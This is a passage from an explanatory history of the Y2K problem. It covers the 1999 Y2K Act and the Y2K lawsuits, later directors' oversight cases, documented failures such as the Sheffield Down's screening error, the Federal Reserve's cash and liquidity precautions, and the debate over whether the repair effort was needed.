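According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, the National Association of Manufacturers was expected to press the next Congress to go further and limit damages for Y2K failures. The Senate committee feared a "domino effect", in which one company's failure would make it and its business partners break their contracts and sue each other.

Supporters of a new law often cited an estimate that Y2K litigation would cost $1 trillion, and attributed it to Lloyd's of London. Howard Nations, a trial lawyer, traced the figure's origin in testimony to Congress, *There Is No Need For Federal Legislation Regarding Y2K Liability* (Nations, 1999). Ann Coffou of the research firm Giga Information Group had told a House committee in March 1997 that the costs could perhaps exceed $1 trillion. A speaker later quoted this at a Lloyd's conference, and people began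 attributing the estimate to Lloyd's. Nations said it was only ever guesswork.

Clinton repeatedly threatened to veto the *Y2K Act* (1999), according to Computerworld's *Clinton signs Y2K Act into law*, but he signed it on 20 July after his administration won changes. The act covered lawsuits filed after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred before 2003.

Before suing for damages, a claimant had to send the company a detailed written notice. The company had 30 days to reply and, if it offered a remedy or mediation, another 60 days to complete it. Claimants also had to describe the defect and their losses in detail when they filed suit. They could not recover losses they could have avoided by using available information, including the company's own warnings. Together the two laws gave companies a strong reason to publish what they knew, because a customer who ignored a published fix could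 lose much of the claim.

Large class actions could move from state to federal court. A claim about a defective product could proceed as a class action only if the defect was material for most of the group. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, were capped at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was lower. The cap covered only businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees and individuals worth no more than $500,000.

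The Act also changed how damages were divided when several companies were at fault. Suppose a date fault ruins $100,000 worth of refrigerated medicine, and the pharmacy sues for negligence. The software maker is 60 per cent to blame but bankrupt, and the installer is 40 per cent to blame. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, which many states kept in some form, the installer could have to pay the full $100,000. Under the Act, it pays its own $40,000 and, on the natural reading of the text, 40 per cent of the software maker's unpaid $60,000, which is $24,000. The pharmacy recovers $64,000. If the installer was reckless, its contribution to the unpaid share rises by half, adding $12,000. If the installer was only 10 per cent to blame and not reckless, the pharmacy recovers $19,000.

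Consumers who sued individually over a defective consumer product could still recover the whole sum from a solvent defendant, as could people of modest means with large losses. The Act did not apply to physical injury or death, or to most securities claims. An earlier House bill would have capped directors' personal liability at the greater of $100,000 or a year's pay, and would have excused companies that made "reasonable efforts". The final Act included neither provision, so directors relied on the same protections as before.

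### What consumer groups and trial lawyers objected to

Nations argued that existing law already rewarded companies that tried to fix the problem, and proposed calling the bill the "Procrastinators Protection Act". He said the business judgment rule protected careful directors, and ordinary commercial law let buyers recover from sellers of defective goods. Fear of paying damages gave companies a reason to repair their systems, and weakening that fear months before the deadline would help those that had waited.

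Nations' best example was Robert Courtney, an obstetrician in New Jersey. In 1996 Courtney paid Medical Manager $13,000 for a computer system that the salesman said would last at least ten years. A year later the company told him that the system would not handle dates in 2000 properly and an upgrade would cost $25,000. Courtney sued on behalf of some 17,000 customers. Within two months the company offered a free patch to everyone who had bought its systems after 1990. Nations calculated that the suit had saved doctors $425 million, which assumes that all of them would otherwise have paid full price for the upgrade. The real saving was probably much smaller, but the free patch is good evidence that a lawsuit could speed up repairs.

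On 1 July 1999, just before the final vote, the consumer group Public Citizen attacked the compromise in *Y2K Legislation Hurts Consumers, Small Businesses* (1999). In one example, a grocer whose computer failed on 1 January might have to wait until the end of March to sue, and could go out of business in the meantime. The criticism was fair, though the grocer could seek a court order immediately, because the notice rule did not cover suits that sought only an order and no money.

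Public Citizen also warned that a pharmacy forced to close might recover only a small part of its losses if one of the companies at fault could not pay. This was true when the company that could pay was only slightly to blame, as the $19,000 case shows. But the Act's rule on lost profits was harsher. In a negligence suit, a business generally could not recover lost sales unless its contract allowed it or the loss came from physical damage to other property.

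In the group's last example, a small chemical company that neglected its computers and poisoned a neighbourhood would face at most $250,000 in punitive damages. The group overstated the danger, because residents who became ill could sue outside the Act, where the limit did not apply.

President Clinton called the Y2K Act "extraordinary, time-limited legislation" in his *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act* (Clinton, 1999) and asked courts to read it narrowly. He promised to watch for companies that had done little about the problem and then used the Act to defeat claims from people they had harmed.

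### The lawsuits that came

Produce Palace, a Michigan food store, filed the first American Y2K lawsuit in June 1997 because its cash registers crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. The case settled for $260,000. The registers' manufacturer paid $250,000, and the retailer that sold them paid $10,000.

Produce Palace's registers were already failing, but most early claimants' systems had not yet failed, which made their cases much weaker. The solicitor Susan McGhie Sang, in *Battling over the Bug* (2000), reviewed the American cases at the time of the rollover. Claimants had lost every decided case she found, mostly because they had not yet suffered any damage. Users of Quicken, a personal finance program, complained that they would have to buy an upgrade for online banking. A New York court dismissed the claims because the software had not failed and nobody had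 yet paid for the upgrade.

Buyers who sued before their software failed could lose because they had not yet suffered a loss, but if they waited, their warranty or their time to sue could run out. In another New York case, the buyer had a 90-day warranty, and the defect would not appear until about two years after it expired. A hotel company that had bought a reservation system in 1992 lost because it had only four years from delivery to sue. Sang found that the buyers who did well had negotiated settlements, often for a free upgrade.

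Some large companies tried to recover their repair costs from insurers. GTE, a telephone company, claimed $381 million under policies that covered the "distortion or corruption" of computer data. Others argued that Y2K repairs fell under a clause, taken from marine insurance, that requires the insurer to repay an owner for steps taken to save the property from harm. Insurers replied that the date fault was a defect in the companies' own systems, not an accident. Kmart's insurers also argued that the retailer had spent the money to comply with the 1998 Disclosure Act, although that law did not require repairs. Courts were unsympathetic to the claims. The Port of Seattle lost in a Washington state appeals court in 2002, and GTE lost in a federal appeals court in 2004.

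### GAO's count

GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (September 2000) identified 95 lawsuits that raised Y2K issues. Two were filed in 1997, 51 in 1998, 41 in 1999 and one in 2000. Parties could invoke the Act in the 42 suits filed after 1 January 1999, and one side had done so in 18 of them.

Defendants were the first to invoke the Y2K Act in 15 of the 18 cases. They used it mostly to move suits into federal court, challenge class actions or require mediation. Three hospitals, for example, sued the software company Keane on behalf of a group of hospitals that had each paid about $300,000 or more for a records system. The class action ended because the judge found that the group had at most 81 members, and the Act required 100.

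In another case, a magazine publisher sued the makers and sellers of its telephone system, claiming that they planned to charge 100,000 customers $6,000 each for repairs. The Act required mediation only for the named claimant, and the publisher objected that the defendants could therefore end the whole class action by fixing one telephone system. The judge ordered mediation anyway, and the parties failed to agree.

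None of the 18 cases was a shareholder suit against directors. GAO could easily have missed some cases, since only Hawaii and New Jersey said they could search their state court records for Y2K suits. It also had no figures for disputes that ended after a notice without reaching court.

### Why there was no wave

Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the count, told IT World Canada that big companies had mostly used the Act to delay or sidetrack relief for consumers. Harris Miller, president of a computer industry association, said it had saved companies from a "legal firestorm". Both explanations imply that the Act had a large effect.

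GAO's list of lawsuits suggests a simpler explanation, that most of the expected suits were never filed because little broke. The only suit on the list from 2000 was Owens Corning's claim against its insurer, filed in March, so GAO found none filed after the rollover by a customer whose supplier's computer had failed. The waiting period could have held back suits for damages until about April, and some may have reached the courts too late for GAO's research, which ended in August. But the waiting period only delayed suits, and the Act left people free to sue over injuries and to enforce their contracts. If large numbers had suffered serious losses, many would have sued.

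The Act may still have had a small effect. It probably discouraged some class actions in the second half of 1999, and the threat of mediation may have encouraged settlements. Supporters also hoped that it would let companies spend their last months on repairs instead of lawyers, but nobody can measure whether it did. Fear of lawsuits may also have helped prevent failures, as Nations predicted. If so, the liability rules that the Act weakened were partly responsible for how few serious failures occurred in 2000.

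### The duty of oversight since 2000

No Y2K case tested Allen's duty of oversight, but lawsuits over later disasters did. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty and treated a breach as disloyalty to the company, so a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages. Shareholders must show that the board either made no attempt to set up a reporting system or set one up and then consciously ignored it.

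In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed shareholders' claims that Citigroup's directors had failed in their oversight duties by ignoring signs of trouble in the mortgage market before the bank lost billions. The court distinguished failing to stop illegal conduct from failing to foresee that a business risk would turn out badly, and held that directors should not be liable for the second. Most Y2K failures would have been of the second kind, because a retailer that underestimates a date fault has misjudged a risk without breaking a law.

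*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for risks at the centre of a business. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, a bacterium, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had made any effort to monitor food safety, and let the suit go ahead. The court reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. Y2K managers had used the same phrase for their most important computers.

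Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning to Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes in which flight-control software had pushed the planes' noses down. The court allowed claims that the board had no system of its own for monitoring aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

Shareholder suits over computer security have been less successful. When Marriott bought the Starwood hotel chain in 2016, hackers had already been inside Starwood's reservation system for years. In 2021 the Court of Chancery called cybersecurity an increasingly critical risk, but it dismissed the suit against Marriott's directors, who had received regular reports on it. The directors of SolarWinds, a software company, had a weaker defence. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's product, which then reached thousands of customers, and the complaint alleged that the full board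 had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. The court dismissed that suit too, in 2022. It considered the reporting to the board poor, but it did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith or knowingly let the company break the law.

By contrast, in 2023 the same court allowed a suit claiming that Facebook's directors had let the company violate a federal privacy order. The case settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial. Also in 2023, the court ruled in a case about McDonald's that senior officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A chief information officer who hid a failing repair programme could now face such a claim alongside the directors.

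Under these rulings, the outcome of a Y2K suit today would depend heavily on whether the law required the company to be ready. Most oversight claims about AI would likewise depend heavily on the company's legal obligations. A bank board that never asked for a Y2K report after October 1998 would have ignored binding federal standards, and its directors would face a serious risk of liability. Equally careless directors of a supermarket chain would probably not be held liable, provided that the failure harmed only the company's profits.

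## What failed, and what was overestimated

GAO's count of lawsuits suggests that little broke badly in January 2000. Many computers still failed in small ways, a good number of them before the rollover. Officials also prepared for widespread failures of embedded chips and a rush to withdraw cash, but both dangers turned out much smaller than they had feared.

### Failures before the rollover

In May 1998 Miller, president of the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), told Congress that 44 per cent of organisations had already suffered a Y2K failure. The figure came from a survey by the ITAA, whose members included companies that sold repairs. *Information Technology Assn. of America testimony to Congress, May 7, 1998* (Miller, 1998) does not define a failure or give the number of replies. It warns of an "inevitable train wreck" and proposes a $500 million emergency fund so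 that agencies could hire private firms when their systems broke. *This bug bytes!* (Middleton) reports that the 44 per cent was a share of the technology managers who responded. Managers who had already had trouble may have been more likely to reply.

Another survey produced similar numbers, which makes ITAA's more believable. Rubin Systems questioned between 128 and 152 large American companies each time for the consulting firm Cap Gemini America. The share that had had a failure was 7 per cent in December 1997 and 37 per cent in March 1998, according to the first report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. It reached 55 per cent in early 1999 and 72 per cent by June, according to ESJ's *Survey* (1999). By September it was 75 per cent.

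Most of these failures produced wrong numbers. IndustryWeek's *Survey finds firms unprepared for Y2K* (1999) put "financial miscalculation or loss" at the top of the September list, at 92 per cent. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) put business disruptions at only 2 per cent but still called the survey "chilling". The retailer Sears described a typical failure in Computerworld's *Y2K glitches rise*. It could not schedule orders with a manufacturer for a few days because one of its partners had put faulty code into their shared ordering system. Some observers suspected that companies were hiding worse cases.

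Failures became more common as 2000 approached because more programs were handling dates after 1999. In late December 1999, some British shops could not take cards because their card readers checked dates four days ahead. Engineers had mostly fixed the fault by the morning of 30 December. GAO told Congress a month later that it had affected about 5 per cent of the terminals that banks had supplied.

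### Five failures of 2000

The US Defense Department had the most alarming failure of the rollover weekend. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, one of its satellite intelligence systems stopped producing usable information. The satellites were working, but the ground station could not process what they sent. The department switched to backup procedures and ran below its normal peacetime level until 3 January, when the station returned to full service. It said it had met its high-priority needs throughout. GAO relied on the department's own account, which does not identify the program that failed or explain why it failed.

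In a smaller failure, an error in one Chicago bank's communications software delayed Medicare payments to hospitals and nursing homes. The bank handled electronic payments for six of the contractors that paid them, and the error stopped it from receiving the contractors' files. The contractors sent diskettes by overnight post until the bank had fixed and tested the software on 6 January. At least $50 million arrived a day late, but within the 30 days that Medicare allowed.

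Medicare also received claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers who had not upgraded their systems. One contractor received about 11,000 of them in two weeks and corrected the dates itself. Medicare's managers were uneasy about changing a claim without the provider's agreement, so they told the contractor to send the claims back instead.

Double billing affected far more people. More than 7,000 small shops and mail-order firms using CyberCash's card-processing program had not installed a free upgrade. The company said it had told them in February 1999 that they would need it. In January 2000 the old version submitted some charges more than once, and card companies counted over 470,000 duplicates. The card companies refused to settle payments for those merchants until they upgraded. By 19 January more than 5,800 had done so. A week later, two big card companies told GAO they had reversed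 the vast majority of the duplicates. GAO did not report how much money customers were temporarily missing.

The evidence is much weaker for the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, which appears in many lists of Y2K failures. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, mentions an "outage" there, but its appendix lists only improper calculations in the system that priced options, with no duration or loss. Deseret News repeated the word "outage". The appendix is more specific and probably more accurate, so the exchange may never have stopped trading.

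The worst documented harm was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its laboratory used a program called Pathlan to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, based on a blood test and the woman's weight, age and length of pregnancy. The hospital's acting chief executive told The Independent (*Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*) that the fault lay in how the program handled age. The risk rises with age, so a program that put a woman's age too low would underestimate her risk.

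A Y2K error led a hospital to tell about 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome was low when it was high. The error went unnoticed for four months. The official inquiry found that four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others chose late abortions (The Independent, *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*). Some of the four might have continued their pregnancies even with a correct result, but the error denied them the chance to decide in time.

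The laboratory ran about 18,000 such tests a year, so roughly one result in forty was wrong over those four months. Each wrong result looked like an ordinary low-risk one. No other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so no other laboratory could have noticed the fault. As with the pension system that computes an age of 45, the program kept running and gave a believable answer.

The smaller failures in the table come from GAO's testimony and the Senate committee's appendix.

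| Place | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | About $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks did not reach the Treasury, on a day when the bank processed about $5 billion | Overnight |
| Florida and Kentucky | About 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky could not claim unemployment benefit by telephone and had to post forms | Until 4 and 7 January |
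| Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed, and staff dispatched officers by hand | Until 19 January |
| Godiva's New York shop | The tills and every other system failed | Up to three hours |
| Oak Ridge nuclear weapons plant | A file transfer failed, and staff moved the data on magnetic tape | A short time |
| Manatee County, Florida | Wrong utility bills for 20,000 customers | Correct bills went out a month late |

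In the last two cases the repairs seem to have caused trouble. At Oak Ridge, one part of the software began writing four-digit years while the transfer program still expected two digits. Manatee County's bills went wrong after changes meant to fix the date fault. Ameritech, a telephone company, also had to reprint the government pages of Milwaukee's directory because its Y2K update had filled them with errors.

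### How officials collected reports

In June 1999 President Clinton set up the Information Coordination Center in Washington to monitor the rollover. Between 28 December and 7 January, federal agencies, states and trade associations sent it reports twice a day, and sooner if something important changed. Each organization rated its own service green for normal, yellow for reduced or red for significantly reduced, whatever the cause. About 750 local governments also reported directly. The Defense Department used a classified line, and American embassies reported on their host countries.

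Staff at the centre also followed up press and online reports. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, the Food and Drug Administration investigated and found that the story was false.

The system served its purpose well, which was to spot disruptions large enough to need help, but it could not produce a full count of faults. An organisation that fixed a fault without losing service stayed green and could choose whether to mention the fault in a remarks box. GAO found that some organisations wrote at length in the box and others left it empty. The government could not make private companies report anything. John Koskinen said on 3 January that some were probably "having computer glitches and not reporting it to us".

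Reports from abroad were even less complete. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) ran a website where 159 countries posted their own status. Thirty-two of them, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. The Senate committee's list includes a register office in England recording births in 1900, prison doors failing in British Columbia, and tills breaking down in Norwegian 7-Eleven shops.

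Some of these blanks may be honest, because the website's questions were mainly about problems that reduced a whole sector's capacity. A country where only a few tills had broken could truthfully report none. But Senator Robert Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, and that some had later denied real problems. Companies everywhere also had little to gain from publicizing faults they had already fixed.

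The lists also include incidents that may have had nothing to do with dates. The committee warned that it could not verify each one or attribute it to Y2K. Its appendix gives no cause for a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, or a satellite television failure in Malaysia. Equipment breaks down every day. Computerworld's *Y2K* pointed out that 1 to 2 per cent of America's 227,000 cash machines, or about 2,300 to 4,500, were out of order or empty at any moment.

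Reporting also stopped early. Gartner expected failures to peak in the middle of 2000, with some continuing into 2003. The coordination centre ended its daily reports on 31 January, with a brief return planned for the leap day, and the Senate committee disbanded on 29 February. The Sheffield laboratory was still issuing wrong results at that point, so neither record includes the most serious known failure.

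Nobody can say how many systems failed, but officials and journalists could hardly have missed a long blackout or a banking collapse. The claim that no country suffered a serious breakdown is therefore reliable. Much less is known about how often programs kept running but produced wrong data, because those errors were reported only if someone noticed them, traced them to a date problem and admitted them.

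### Embedded chips

In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the forecast to 0.001 per cent. A company with 100,000 chips in its factories would have expected 2,000 to 3,000 failures on the first forecast and one on the second. The Senate committee published both forecasts in its final report but did not name the people who produced them or describe the chips they had sampled.

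An error that large suggests the forecasters were not all counting the same thing. The lawyer Robert Crotty cited experts who expected far more chips to mishandle dates than to fail completely. The rate also depends on the sample, because many chips keep no calendar, and a rate for all chips will be far lower than a rate for those that keep one.

The word "failure" also misled people. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a failure in equipment with embedded chips often meant that managers got wrong information while the machine kept working. In January 2000, some medical analysers printed the wrong date but gave correct results, and a tissue-processing machine at a veterans' hospital would not run automatically but worked by hand. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults, none in a safety system. The center complained that people too seldom asked "So what?" when they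 heard that a system was not ready.

The high estimate probably influenced a good deal of planning, though the committee did not identify any plans that relied on it. In many countries, worries about electricity and telephones were mainly about chips. Company and national contingency plans routinely covered power cuts, and some organisations expected regional or national blackouts that would cause humanitarian emergencies in the northern winter. Gartner's forecast, which the committee reprinted, showed a separate spike of embedded failures at the rollover. Many utilities and companies kept extra staff on duty that night or switched to manual operation.

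It was reasonable to take the first estimate seriously because, when the work started, nobody knew which power stations, telephone exchanges or chemical plants contained chips that depended on the date, and engineers could find out only by testing. The mistake was to keep quoting one rate for every kind of chip as test results accumulated. Companies made this worse by keeping their results private, partly for fear of lawsuits. If they had pooled them earlier, the forecast would probably have fallen sooner and others could have skipped much of the checking. The committee conceded that the forecast had been far too high but still judged the national effort necessary.

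### Cash

The Federal Reserve was preparing for what people might do, whether or not any computers failed. In April, Kelley (1999), its governor in charge of Y2K, told Congress in *Year 2000 progress* that actions "based upon fear or bad information" might threaten the economy more than the faults themselves. Even a bank with perfect computers could run out of cash if customers doubted it and all withdrew their money at once.

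The Federal Reserve had therefore ordered 11 billion banknotes worth $267 billion the year before, for ordinary needs as well as for the rollover. Its next order was for 9 billion notes worth $67 billion. According to Computerworld, it expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of 1999, compared with its usual $150 billion. That was more than enough to replace all the notes circulating inside the United States, about $170 billion.

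Some people thought this contradicted the Federal Reserve's advice that nobody needed extra cash. Kelley replied that Congress required the Fed to supply as much currency as the public wanted, whatever the Fed thought of the reasons.

Banks ordered a great deal of extra cash before the rollover, but few customers seem to have made large withdrawals. The Federal Reserve sent banks about $80 billion in the last quarter of 1999, up from $23 billion a year earlier, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). City National, which had raised its vault cash by about half, said only a handful of customers had made sizeable withdrawals, mostly for holidays abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands* (1999). American Banker's *Fed recalls extra Y2K cash* (2000) reported that Federal Reserve officials saw little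 sign of major withdrawals over the New Year weekend. Banks began returning the surplus within days.

A few people did stock up. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that American food and drug sales were well above normal at the end of the year. It also reported that at least one bank worldwide ran out of cash and closed for a day. This may be the rural bank in the Philippines that, according to the Senate committee's list, declared a holiday to stop massive withdrawals.

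The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans because customers might turn deposits into cash and borrowers might want more credit than usual, according to its final rule in the Federal Register (1999). From 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000, any sound bank with acceptable collateral could borrow without first showing that it had tried elsewhere. The rate was 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target for overnight interest rates, so that banks would normally find private lenders cheaper. Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States*. Fewer than a dozen banks asked for these loans over the rollover weekend.

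Securities dealers, who borrow large sums every day to pay for the government bonds they hold, could not use this facility. They were confident in their own computers but could not judge anyone else's, so many firms planned to lend and trade less around the new year. Drossos and Hilton (2000), in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change*, point out that this caution could itself have caused the breakdown they feared. A dealer that could not borrow might have defaulted even if every computer worked.

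In response, the Federal Reserve sold options to dealers. Each option gave the holder the right to borrow $50 million from it overnight, against securities, on a chosen day between 23 December and 12 January. The interest rate was again 1.5 percentage points above the target, so a dealer would use the option only if the market rate was higher.

The options cost very little. At the most expensive auction, on 3 November, a dealer paid about $31,000 for a set of options to borrow $1 billion on each business day of the week around the new year. By the last auction, on 1 December, the price had fallen to about $3,900. Counting each weekly set once, the options covered $481 billion of loans, and the Federal Reserve collected just over $6 million for them. Dealers used none of them, according to Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*, because market rates never rose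 high enough to make using them worthwhile.

Drossos and Hilton, who wrote for the bank that ran the auctions, accept that nobody can prove the options prevented a disruption. Their best evidence is that the extra interest markets expected borrowers to pay over the new year fell substantially when the Federal Reserve announced the details, and again after the early auctions. Other things were also improving that autumn, as banks finished their tests, so the options probably deserve only part of the credit.

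These precautions seem to have cost the Federal Reserve little. Printing costs depend mainly on the number of notes, not their face value, so a large reserve of $50 and $100 notes was inexpensive. The Federal Reserve Board charged its regional banks $485 million for new currency in 1999, compared with $409 million in 1998. The $76 million increase only roughly measures the extra cost, because it includes other changes in printing. Some of the money was also just spent earlier than usual, since the Federal Reserve planned to use up the surplus as old notes wore out and to print less in 2000. Commercial banks paid for extra guards and held cash that earned no interest, and nobody seems to have added up those costs.

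The chip forecast led people to spend money on a danger that better information would have shown to be small. Better information about computers would have done less to reduce the danger of a bank run, which depended on what millions of customers believed. The Federal Reserve had to order banknotes months in advance, so it could not wait to see whether customers panicked. In 2003 it redesigned its ordinary lending to banks along the lines of its Y2K lending facility, charging a higher interest rate and no longer requiring banks to try other lenders first.

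## Was the effort necessary? The countries and firms that did little

The Federal Reserve's banknotes and loan options were cheap precautions. Repairing and testing computers cost far more, and within days of the rollover people were asking whether the money had been wasted. Doubters pointed to countries and small firms that seemed to have done very little and still had few problems.

### What the cost estimates included

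The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put American spending at $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The federal figure is close to OMB's own, but the $100 billion is much rougher. It came from the Commerce Department, whose paper *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) relied on two estimates that analysts had made in different ways.

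Analysts at the Federal Reserve added up what companies had disclosed in their SEC filings and estimated that the private sector spent $50 billion on Y2K between 1998 and 2000. They thought this figure might be too low. They put spending at another $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for states and local governments. IDC, a market research firm, surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses and estimated $114 billion for 1995 to 2001. It counted the work of companies' own staff as well as purchases, but left out legal fees and the cost of chips in equipment other than computers. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total lay between $50 billion and $150 billion.

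Other estimates varied even more:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve analysts | United States, 1998–2000 | $65 billion |
| IDC, for the Commerce Department | United States, 1995–2001 | $114 billion |
| IDC, in a separate project | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private companies worldwide | $200 billion |
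| IDC, in the separate project | Worldwide | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | $500 billion |

Many organisations had estimated their own costs with a rule of thumb of a dollar per line of code. The railway Union Pacific, for example, had 12 million lines and expected the work to take 200,000 hours. At a dollar a line, that is a plausible $60 an hour. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that automated tools had cut the cost from $1 or $2 a line in 1996 to a few cents, so the rule overstated the cost of work that started late.

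A bigger difficulty is that the estimates mix repairs with replacements that companies already had in mind. Brown and Campbell admitted that it was often hard to separate Y2K spending from normal maintenance and upgrades, and the Senate committee noted that much of the money came out of existing computer budgets. Suppose a company planned to buy a new payroll system for $1 million in 2003 but bought it in 1999 because of Y2K. Under the SEC's guidance, the whole $1 million normally counted as a Y2K cost. But the company lost only four years' use of the money, worth about $240,000 at 7 per cent interest, and it got the new system four years early. So even if the date fault was harmless, not all of the $100 billion was wasted.

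Keith Rankin, a New Zealand columnist, went further in *Y2K*, published on 6 January 2000. He argued that the benefits exceeded the costs because the deadline had forced a general review of old software that private companies would never have started otherwise. He thought the foundations were now "more like rock than sand". That was too hopeful, because many repairers had used windowing, which, as Dylan Mulvin complained, only deferred the problem. Brown and Campbell also pointed out that the American economy was close to full employment, so repairing dates kept programmers from more productive work.

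### Why a quiet New Year proved so little

A disaster that people prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never coming. A small calculation shows how much this prevention paradox matters.

Before the rollover, an observer might have given each of two views a 50 per cent chance of being right. On the "danger" view, unrepaired systems would cause serious breakdowns, but repairs would prevent nearly all of them. On the "nuisance" view, unrepaired systems would cause only scattered, minor trouble. The table gives invented probabilities of a quiet New Year under each view, and the probability the observer should assign to the danger view afterwards.

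| What she observes | Chance of this on the danger view | Chance of this on the nuisance view | Probability of the danger view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet New Year in a country that made its repairs | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| The same, and also a quiet New Year in a country that repaired nothing | 10% | 98% | 9% |
| The same, but there is an even chance that the second country had made its repairs after all | 50% | 98% | 32% |

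To get the last column, she multiplies the odds between the two views by the ratio of the two chances. A quiet New Year in the United States turns odds of 1 to 1 into 0.92 to 1, so she learns almost nothing. A quiet New Year in a truly unprepared country multiplies the odds by about a tenth and should nearly settle the matter. If she is unsure how unprepared that country was, most of the force of the comparison disappears. (The 50 per cent in the last row is the average of 90 and 10.)

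Several quiet countries would be stronger evidence than one, but only if their results were independent. If the same few manufacturers had fixed the equipment in all of them, ten would be little better evidence than one.

### Italy, Russia and other quiet countries

Italy was the doubters' favourite example, because it used computers widely and had started late. The government appointed a Y2K coordinator in late 1998 but for months gave him no money, no employees and nowhere to work. Officials from across the government did not hold a joint meeting about the problem until August or September 1999, according to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), an account of what Y2K managers told each other at a conference in late January 2000. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

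Nothing serious went wrong in Italy. Terry Holzer, who managed an electricity cooperative in Montana, called the extensive preparations "somewhat of an overkill" in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite*. He said he had heard that Italy only started preparing in September and was fine.

Italy had probably done more than Holzer had heard. When the coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby explains that multinational companies had been working with the utilities and other important businesses, and nobody had thought to inform the government. Motorola, for example, paid overtime for technical support that helped Italian paging and radio networks run without trouble over the New Year, according to the news report *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite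 Wasn't Worse*. Six weeks before the rollover, Brown and Campbell judged most of the G7 countries, which include Italy, to be only slightly less prepared than Canada.

The story about the Italian utilities is second-hand, but American officials were acting on similar information before the rollover, which suggests that Y2K managers did not invent this explanation afterwards. In autumn 1999, US embassies asked multinational companies how vulnerable they were to failures at local utilities. The companies weren't very worried, because they had been working with those utilities. By November the government expected few serious disruptions abroad and decided not to send large stocks of emergency supplies overseas or evacuate American citizens.

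Russia had also done more than is usually said. According to Umpleby, Western officials learned in the spring of 1999 that the monitoring systems at Russian and Ukrainian nuclear reactors would not handle the new year correctly. Shutting the reactors down would not have made them safe, because a reactor core stays hot for months and needs electricity to pump cooling water around it. The automatic controls at coal, oil and gas plants also had date faults, but staff ran those plants by hand. American and European engineers helped repair the essential equipment. Even so, the people who had done this work were astonished that no problems occurred, which suggests that they had overestimated either the danger or how much still needed repair.

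South Korea usually appears on the same list. Those who cite it seldom say what it spent or which systems it left alone, so its uneventful rollover is weak evidence for either side. Paraguay's coordinator had predicted disruptions severe enough to force the government to declare martial law, but they didn't happen. Rankin offered The Gambia as a counter-example, a poor country that had "major problems on the night". He didn't describe them, and one such case cannot show how other countries would have fared.

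Spending varied enormously. The International Y2K Cooperation Center calculated a spending index for 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems each had, which ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The center argued that the real differences were smaller, because some countries' costs were easier to see than others' and late starters paid less for the same work. If repairing a line of code cost $1 in 1996 and 5 cents in 1999, a late starter would have paid a twentieth as much for the same repairs. That would explain a good part of the gap, but Bulgaria's figure is so low that the country very likely did less work as well.

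The Senate committee offered four explanations for the quiet abroad:

- Analysts knew little about how far other countries relied on computers, or how ready those countries were.
- Countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. They used tools and lessons from the early starters, and many simply set their clocks back.
- Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and had a strong influence on the countries around them.
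- Utilities and companies that had started too late switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

These explanations do not all support the committee's view that the effort was necessary. If multinational companies and late work had repaired the important systems, Italy was not unprepared, and its quiet New Year is little evidence that the effort was unnecessary. But if analysts had overestimated how much other countries relied on computers, there was less to repair than they had claimed. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, conceded that his department might have "extrapolated to the rest of the world" American business practices. In an interview republished by the Co-Intelligence Institute, Koskinen also cited lower dependence on computers as a reason, along with the lessons that latecomers could borrow.

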